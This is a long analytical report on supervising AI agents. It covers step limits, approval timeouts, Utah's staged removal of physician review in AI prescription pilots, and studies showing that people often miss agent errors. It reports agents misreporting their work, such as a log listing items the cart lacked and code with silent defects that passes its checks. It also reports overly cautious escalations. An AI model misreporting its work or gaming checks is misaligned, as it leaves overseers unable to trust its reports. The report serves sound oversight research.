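Suppose the hospital's agent cancels the old blood-thinner order in its seventh round and spends its eighth and last reading an error message. The patient is left with no order, which may be more dangerous than the wrong dose. The cap worked as designed, but it stopped the agent between cancelling the old order and entering the new one, two steps that belong together.

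Much agent software treats reaching the cap as an error. OpenAI's kit stops the run with an exception unless the developer has supplied a handler that returns a prepared message. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that they could not retrieve the results of work that seemed complete. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows a better pattern, in which the program tracks the remaining steps and returns what it has before they run out. The program could use the same count to stop an agent from starting a change it has too few steps left to finish. A hospital could also offer "replace this order" as a single tool call, so that the agent could not reach the limit between cancelling the old order and placing the new one.

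The Toronto campaign avoids the problem because each injection produces a complete measurement. If the budget runs out after 12 injections, the researcher has 12 finished measurements and no half-used sample in the machine.

Rollback helps, but it often covers less than people expect. Claude Code can rewind edits the agent made directly to files, but Anthropic warns that it does not track files changed by shell commands. Two agents that reach the same result can therefore leave very different amounts of cleanup. For physical work and messages already sent, the best remedy is usually a further action that limits the harm. The agent must have enough budget left to take that action, or a person must take over.

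### When nobody answers a request

An agent that needs approval may ask when the researcher is asleep or the pharmacist is with a patient. It can wait, treat silence as a refusal, pass the request to a second person, or go ahead without approval.

Waiting for approval is technically easy. OpenAI's kit can save the state of a paused run and resume it later. But some systems treat a waiting agent as a broken one, and AWS warns that one of its services will end a session after 15 minutes if the wait blocks the regular health check. The request also goes out of date during the wait. A pharmacist who approves a dose at five o'clock may be approving a calculation based on the morning's blood test. The approval should therefore expire, and the agent should read the chart again before it acts.

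AWS recommends setting a time limit on every request and, if it expires, turning to a second reviewer or a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the action. Similarly, Anthropic's kit in its default mode denies any action that needs approval if the developer has provided no way to ask for it. Blocking is the right default for most software, and it would have saved the data at PocketOS. But it is safe only when doing nothing is safe, which is not the case when a wrong dose is already live or a reactor is overheating.

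| Kind of action | Example | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs little | Starting a new measurement campaign | Wait, then let the request expire |
| Irreversible, and safe to leave undone | Deleting a storage volume | Refuse |
| Dangerous to leave undone, and needs judgment | Correcting an overdose that is live in a chart | Pass to a second person within minutes |
| Brings equipment to a safe state that people have already approved | Closing a valve that is adding too much reagent | Proceed and alert a person |

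The third case is the hardest, because the second person may not answer either and probably knows less about the patient. AWS advises storing the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences with the request, which would help someone new to the case decide. The hospital still needs a last resort that a clinician has chosen in advance, such as an alarm on the ward, because neither refusing nor proceeding is acceptable.

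The Toronto agent's requests waited for the researcher. Waiting suited the task because people had already stopped the reactions before the plate reached the instrument, and a measurement an hour later would probably give much the same answer. Liu and colleagues suggest studying reaction speeds next, with the agent deciding when to take each sample. In that experiment, an hour's wait for approval could ruin the result.

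## Utah's prescribing pilots: escalation rules and the gradual removal of review

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions by chatting with an AI agent from Doctronic, a health technology company. At first, Doctronic's physicians approved each renewal before it went to a pharmacy. The company's agreement with the state reduces this review in stages. Once the agent has handled enough cases, physicians check its renewals only after they go to the pharmacy, and later they check only a sample. Utah's regulators have to decide how many good renewals justify letting the agent prescribe without prior approval.

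### A temporary exemption from licensing rules

Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside particular state rules for one company to test a product they would block. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, does this for Doctronic. During a first term of 12 months, to October 2026, the company's AI may authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's existing prescription, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not punish this as unlicensed practice. Either party can end the arrangement at any time, and it can continue past the first term only if the office makes a new decision to extend it.

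The exemption covers only state rules. Federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Each renewal names a licensed physician as its prescriber, but once physicians review only a sample, most renewals will name someone who has never looked at them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for these physicians as unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, under which the Division will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as its named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue.

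The AI may renew about 190 drugs, most of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) listed the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the headache drug butalbital from the drugs the AI may renew.

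Doctronic can still renew some dangerous drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The same memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory results before Doctronic renews these two or the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, so the pilot evidently did not exclude every drug that needs monitoring.

### From the request to the pharmacy

Suppose a patient who takes apixaban has run out of refills. The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle. Doctronic's software matches the name on the label to the patient and reads the drug and dose. It checks for more recent records in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions.

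Next, the AI asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. In the first phase, a physician must approve the recommendation. In later phases, it goes straight to the pharmacy. Doctronic marks the prescription as coming from an AI so the pharmacist can take that into account when reviewing it.

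The weakest part of this process is the information it relies on. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show kidney function, blood pressure or a hospital's discharge notes. If a hospital stopped the apixaban last week because of a bleed, the old prescription may still look active. The AI would then depend on the patient to mention that the drug was stopped.

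The office concedes in its memorandum that missing information matters most in the care of long-term conditions, which is what the pilot covers. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or hold a telehealth appointment before any renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and record the reason if the patient declines. The requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot is supposed to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

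The office also pointed out that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know their history, and Utah limits the emergency refill to 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed.

### What sends a case to a physician

The agreement gives several grounds for escalation. The examples here show how each might apply to the apixaban patient.

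| Ground for escalation | Example |
|---|---|
| Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule | A doctor has since halved the dose |
| The information conflicts | The patient describes taking the drug differently from the label |
| The case is outside guidelines or too complex | The patient has developed kidney disease |
| The patient may have a complication from the drug | The patient reports unusual bruising |
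| The patient asks for a physician | No reason needed |
| The pharmacist has a concern | The pharmacist knows the patient is about to have surgery |

If the software cannot verify a patient's identity or prescription, Doctronic declines the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support rather than referring them to a physician.

Escalation for complexity or complications depends heavily on the AI's own judgment. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" but does not give them. If the AI doesn't recognize that a case is complicated, it won't escalate it. It also can't detect a conflict with a record it has never seen.

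The May memorandum proposes a better escalation rule for blood thinners. Before each renewal, the AI would ask a fixed set of questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, newly started painkillers or aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would go to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would need to see a physician at about day 90. Legion Health, which runs another renewal pilot in the state, already has fixed triggers that include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and pregnancy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Patients can still answer fixed questions wrongly, but physicians can read the rules before anyone relies on them, and auditors can count how often the software broke them.

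### Three phases, and what the 250 counts

Under the original agreement, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterward. Doctronic then moves to a monthly review of 5–10% of renewals, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

News reports disagree about the 250. Some give it as patients, while Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) gave it in January as prescriptions in each drug class. The signed text is clear that it was 250 patients in total. The office has since changed the rule, however. According to its FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. (The FAQ also describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions,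 which does not match the signed text.)

The change greatly increases the number of renewals that physicians must approve in advance. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will approve at least 2,250 renewals before the last group moves to the next stage.

It also protects against an imbalance in the cases. Suppose five of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners. Under the old rule, the AI could have started renewing blood thinners without prior approval based on only those five.

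The pilot has moved slowly and was still in its first phase about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it advances, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. Legion's pilot sets one for physicians' rate of agreement with the AI, which must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000.

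### The first five months

The state published the pilot's first results in May. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. Out of every 100 requests, that comes to roughly:

| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Requests |
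|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | More information needed first | 6 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The six recommendations that a physician questioned matter most for safety, because they would have gone to a pharmacy if prior approval had not been required. They were not necessarily dangerous, since the physician typically wanted something like a laboratory result, and the patient might have been fine without it. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated the disagreements so far as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

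A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and agreed with the AI on most of them. With both reviews counted, at least one physician agreed with the AI in 97% of recommended renewals, a more flattering figure that leaves only about two requests in 100 in dispute. But the second physician saw only cases where the first had objected, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician might also have objected to some of the 66 renewals that the first accepted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes the fairer comparison that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, but it gives no rates.

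Neither figure would have met Legion's 98% mark. The comparison is rough because the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently. Still, it suggests that a numeric pass mark would have kept Doctronic in its first phase. The office, using its discretion, has also kept it there so far.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of requests. If there were 200, the AI would have recommended 144 renewals, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 85% to 95%.

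Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. Their employer has an interest in the result, and automation bias may incline them to accept the AI's recommendation. They also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about a recent fall, a physician reading its summary might see nothing wrong. The office has since started an independent review, which would be most useful if its physicians questioned some of the patients themselves.

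A physician found about two in three of the escalations worthwhile. That looks better than in the coding products, where nearly every request for approval concerned something harmless. Once the pilot reaches its sampling phase, physicians would review 28 escalated cases and four to seven sampled renewals out of every 100 requests, instead of all 100. Since most of the remaining work would be escalations, Doctronic would have to escalate less to cut the workload much further.

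Adam Oskowitz, a physician and Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The office welcomed the system's caution and is in no hurry to reduce it. That seems right, because a change that removes some of the nine unnecessary escalations may also remove some of the 19 good ones. The state would also be relying on cases handled by an earlier version, and the agreement does not restart the count after a major change.

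### How much 250 good cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 independent cases and find no serious errors. If *p* is the true rate of serious errors, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰

An AI that made a serious error in about 1.2% of renewals would have a 5% chance of getting through the first phase without one. So at 95% confidence, a clean first phase rules out only error rates above about 1.2%, or about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. After 1,250 clean cases, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000.

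These limits are roughly three divided by the number of cases. The new rule is much better for individual drug groups. Five clean blood-thinner cases are compatible with a serious error in almost half of all such renewals, while 250 clean cases lower that limit to 1.2%.

The calculation assumes that the physicians catch every serious error. If they catch half, the limit doubles to 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which became less plausible when the count changed from patients to prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once to renew a second or third drug. An unrecorded kidney problem could therefore affect several of one patient's renewals. If 100 patients account for 250 renewals, the limit is about 3% in the worst case, where each patient's renewals are all right or all wrong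 together.

A pass mark has the same problem with small numbers. Legion's 98% mark allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests, and an AI whose true agreement rate was 97% would pass about one time in eight. Every disagreement also counts equally, so an AI that missed four bleeds would pass, but one with five minor disagreements over laboratory tests would fail.

Even so, 250 is not an unreasonable number for the move to the second phase. Physicians still review every case in that phase, though after the renewal, and a further 1,000 patients add a lot of evidence. It is harder to judge whether the later review comes soon enough. If a physician reads an apixaban renewal two weeks afterward and phones the patient about a problem, the patient has already taken two weeks of doses.

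### What a monthly sample could detect

In the third phase, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month. If Doctronic processed 2,000 renewals a month, they would review 100 to 200. The table shows the chance that a month's sample contains at least one serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | Serious errors among 2,000 renewals | Chance that 100 reviews include one | Chance that 200 reviews include one |
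|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 39% | 63% |
| 1.2% | 24 | 70% | 91% |

If the error rate were 0.1%, reviewers who checked 100 cases a month would need about two and a half years for a 95% chance of seeing a single error. They could also easily miss an increase in errors. If an update doubled the rate from 0.5% to 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of finding no errors in the next 100 reviews. A smaller service would have far fewer cases reviewed, since 5% of 200 renewals is ten.

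A sample of this size can reveal a sharp decline in the AI's performance, but it is too small to confirm that the error rate is still very low. Setting a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage would help, as would checking a larger share of renewals for the drugs that can do the most harm. Part of the sample should still be random so that reviewers can estimate the overall error rate. Monthly reviews may also come too late, since a patient may have finished a 30-day supply before anyone checks the renewal.

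The pilot has other ways to find errors. Pharmacists and patients can raise concerns, Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, and a separate AI model reviews all patient conversations. Unlike the sample, these cover every renewal, but people can report only what they notice. A patient who has a stroke while taking the wrong dose may never connect the stroke with the renewal.

### Nolla's acne pilot

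In October 2026 Utah let AI start treatment as well as continue it. Nolla Health's AI assesses a patient's acne and issues a new prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. From the 101st to the 500th patient, physicians review decisions afterward, and from then on they check a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI is already treating some patients.

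The office's FAQ gives a somewhat different schedule for pilots of this type. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops (conditions that must always block a prescription) across hundreds of cases. The final stage requires review of a monthly sample of at least 10% and immediate review of any reported harm. The accounts conflict on whether sampling is weekly or monthly, but in both, later review replaces prior approval and is then reduced to a sample.

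By the same arithmetic, after 100 patients without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. This is weaker evidence than Doctronic must produce, and Nolla's AI has a harder task because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Nolla's lower threshold is still defensible because its AI's mistakes can do much less harm. The AI can choose only from a short list of drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. If one irritates the skin, the patient can usually stop using it.

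The more serious risks come from giving a drug to someone who should not have it. Nolla limits these risks with the kind of fixed rules that Doctronic's original agreement lacked. The software blocks or escalates patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. It never prescribes pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Requiring zero missed hard stops also tests safety more directly than an agreement rate does. The rules still depend on what the patient reports, and a second physician reviewing the same answers would not discover an undisclosed pregnancy.

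The FAQ describes another safeguard that Doctronic's agreement lacks. A severe adverse event or critical system failure automatically pauses Nolla's ability to prescribe without prior approval, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Nolla must report such an event within 24 hours. Under Doctronic's agreement, the office must decide whether to amend or end the arrangement after a serious error. An automatic return to prior approval is valuable in any plan that removes review in stages, because a small sample can show little about safety beforehand.

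### Physicians' objections and the replies

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physicians' conduct, learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a physician reassesses the dose, the side effects and whether the drug is still working.

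The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because the AI carries out a similar assessment and a physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the later phases, which are the reason for having a pilot. The state did offer the board access to the results as they came in, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

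Other critics, writing in JAMA Health Forum in March, objected that there was little evidence of the AI's performance before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic had offered a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But the company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care involves different decisions from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years. The office has since begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic, and its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla provides for sharing data with outside auditors that the office has vetted.

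The critics have also won concessions on liability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Nolla's agreement bans such disclaimers from the start. A company that has to pay for its AI's mistakes has a reason to keep reviewing cases when the state no longer requires it.

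Physicians also worry about losing contact with patients. When patients come in to renew a prescription, the doctor may find an unrelated problem. Doctronic preserves some of that contact by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

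Doctronic's main reply is that the existing system also harms people. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting prescriptions. Even if those estimates are too high, a patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting weeks for an appointment is in danger. A fair test would compare the AI's errors with the harm from such delays. About three months into the pilot, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

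Utah expanded the programme before it had that evidence. In October it approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Doctronic's five-month results, the main evidence the state had published on such a system, came entirely from renewals that a physician had to approve first.

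## How well people notice an agent's mistakes

The physicians who reviewed Utah's renewals had one patient's case in front of them and a professional duty to judge it, but most people who supervise an agent have given it a task so that they can do something else. They can't stop or repair a mistake until they notice it, and experiments suggest that they often fail to notice, even with a full record of the agent's work on the screen.

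### Confirmations, records and watch mode

In 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent was supposed to request approval before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email, and it handed control to the user when a site required a password or payment details. On particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, the user had to supervise Operator closely as it worked, a requirement OpenAI called watch mode.

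OpenAI later folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which kept watch mode for certain sites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent in the company's Atlas browser similarly paused on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching. Both products have since been discontinued. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to a newer agent, ChatGPT Work, and Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) gives 9 August 2026 as Atlas's retirement date.

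Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT Work's browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, has been able to sign in to websites since 25 August. It is unclear whether ChatGPT Work ever requires the user to watch. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a default setting that asks the user before the agent visits a site, and a reviewer model that checks sign-in requests for signs of phishing. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong site, and to review sensitive steps. Anthropic advises users of its own browser agent to stay alert and to stop at once if Claude visits unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information.

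Like watch mode, this advice depends on the user seeing the problem. Software can check that a banking page is open in front of someone, but not that the person has compared the account number with the invoice.

Many agents also keep a step-by-step record, often called a trace, so that someone who was away can check the work afterward. It usually contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

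### Three studies of a browser agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use such a record. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft browser agent that lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology firm and knew something about agents.

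In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Errors remained in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

The mistakes were small and plausible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents have their own prices. Two people noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching then. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed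 three items, but the cart held two.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the errors left at the end, not those the agent had made along the way, so these figures are not catch rates. Some participants also noticed a flaw and accepted it. One knew that a recipe was missing but thought five out of six was probably good enough. Still, the participants were experienced users who had a live view and a full record and could step in at any point, and nearly all of them finished the hardest task with a wrong number.

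Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the supporting screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, saw finished answers and judged whether each was correct. They recognised wrong answers as wrong in nine of 23 cases with the flowchart (39%), 12 of 23 with the linked text (52%) and 15 of 23 with the specification (65%).

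The ranking of the displays is uncertain because each display had its own questions, and the specification's may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more useful. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because steps such as "open the price page, find the youth price, multiply by four" are sensible whether or not the agent found the price.

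For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
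|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The new display's slight gain in accuracy, two more correct judgments, came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. Participants who missed an error were also more confident in their judgment with the new display.

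The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A hospital could easily make the same mistake. A pharmacist who sees a tick beside "dose matches the prescription" will probably assume that the dose has been checked against the prescription, when the tick is based only on the agent's report.

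With 12 people, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only just large enough to make chance unlikely. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. The 54% figure may also be too high for ordinary use, since several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

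### Code that passed its checks

In the browser studies, people only had to judge an answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment in which people had to hand over working code. The 36 participants were given six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote each function, and the participant could read, edit and test it, question the agent, and run a set of automated checks.

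The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect (it broke a requirement but still passed the checks), and one had a visible failure (the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem). The order varied by participant. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it over, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Of the 216 tasks, 214 produced a usable result, including 71 with a silent defect.

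Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant who had failed a task decided the questions might contain traps and checked more carefully from then on. Developers at work rarely get such prompt and complete feedback, so the first-round figure probably better reflects ordinary practice.

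One task shows why the defects were hard to find. The agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance was not zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how close participants came to such a test in the 71 tasks.

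| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Laziness explains little of the failure, since participants made at least one extra check in more than 90% of tasks. Many of those checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code, could not have found the problem. In five tasks, the participant had output on screen that revealed the defect but misread it.

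Participants were also confident when they missed or failed to fix a silent defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 such tasks (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. A manager who asks a reviewer "Are you sure?" will therefore learn very little. Asking "Did you check this one more thoroughly than usual?" might work better, because the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they fixed.

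Outward activity did not show how well people were checking. People who fixed a defect spent a smaller share of the task typing than those who did not, presumably because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. An employer who measured supervision by counting clicks could reward people who were worse at catching mistakes.

Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share fixed.

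The tasks were short, and nothing depended on the result. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and a developer whose agent makes such a mistake once in 50 tasks has much less reason to look for one.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Because the order of the tasks varied, Dissanayake and colleagues could examine whether people check the next task more carefully after an obvious failure. When a silent defect immediately followed a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9%). This suggests that a failure makes people more vigilant and that a single success relaxes them again.

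That interpretation fits older research on automation, but these numbers are too small to support it. The 24 tasks came from only 12 people, and the 11 came from only six. Those six fixed one defect, and fixing one more would have doubled their rate to 18%. The published totals allow for a second fix, because participants fixed 40% of all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round, which is 14, while the counts for the two groups, 12 and one, add up to 13.

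The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment depends on the groups having enough tasks in common, and the researchers name only two that appeared in both.

Fading vigilance also doesn't explain a rate as low as 9%. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if vigilance had simply worn off, the six people should have returned to about that rate. Harder tasks, weaker programmers or bad luck would explain the drop more easily. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive and ask for larger studies that deliberately vary the timing of the warning.

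### Do more interruptions mean better supervision?

Data from real use show how people supervise agents when no experimenter has planted mistakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns (the agent's work after one user message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

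Anthropic interprets experienced users' extra interruptions as a sign that they have changed strategy and are actively monitoring the agent. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder plays down the increase in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, where a heading states that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

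Some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if nobody became more watchful. A user in manual mode who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt. Once the prompts are off, the user can object only by interrupting, so the same objection is counted as an interruption instead of a refusal. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because those who disliked the tool have stopped using it.

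In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude, at most about a third were clearly corrections. In 32%, the user corrected Claude or added technical context they had left out. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about the task. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the shares are approximate.

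Most importantly, the interruption rate doesn't show what share of the agent's mistakes users catch. That would require knowing how often the agent went wrong and how many of those turns the user stopped. Suppose it goes wrong in 8% of newcomers' turns and 20% of experienced users' turns, because experienced users set harder tasks. Even if every interruption caught a mistake, newcomers interrupting 5% of turns would catch 62% of the bad turns, and experienced users interrupting 9% would catch 45%. Experienced users would therefore miss a larger share of the agent's mistakes despite interrupting more often.

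The number of human interventions can fall because an agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A drop could also mean that users are paying less attention, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Anthropic is right that experienced users have not simply stopped supervising, but the Python experiment gives some reason to doubt that they supervise well. People who often delegated work to agents were no better than other participants at finding silent defects. Practice may teach people to notice when an agent is visibly stuck or off course without teaching them to find errors in work that looks finished.

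Agents are also getting harder to watch continuously. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks appeared to involve a person in some way, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, which are also the hardest to check afterward.

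### What developers say they do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning as it worked. They set limits and agreed a plan with the agent beforehand, then did most of their checking after it had finished. They also broke large jobs into small ones, which made the results easier to review and left little to watch.

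Reviewing was laborious because they hadn't written the code, and each correction meant reading it all again in case the agent had changed something else. So they took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know themselves.

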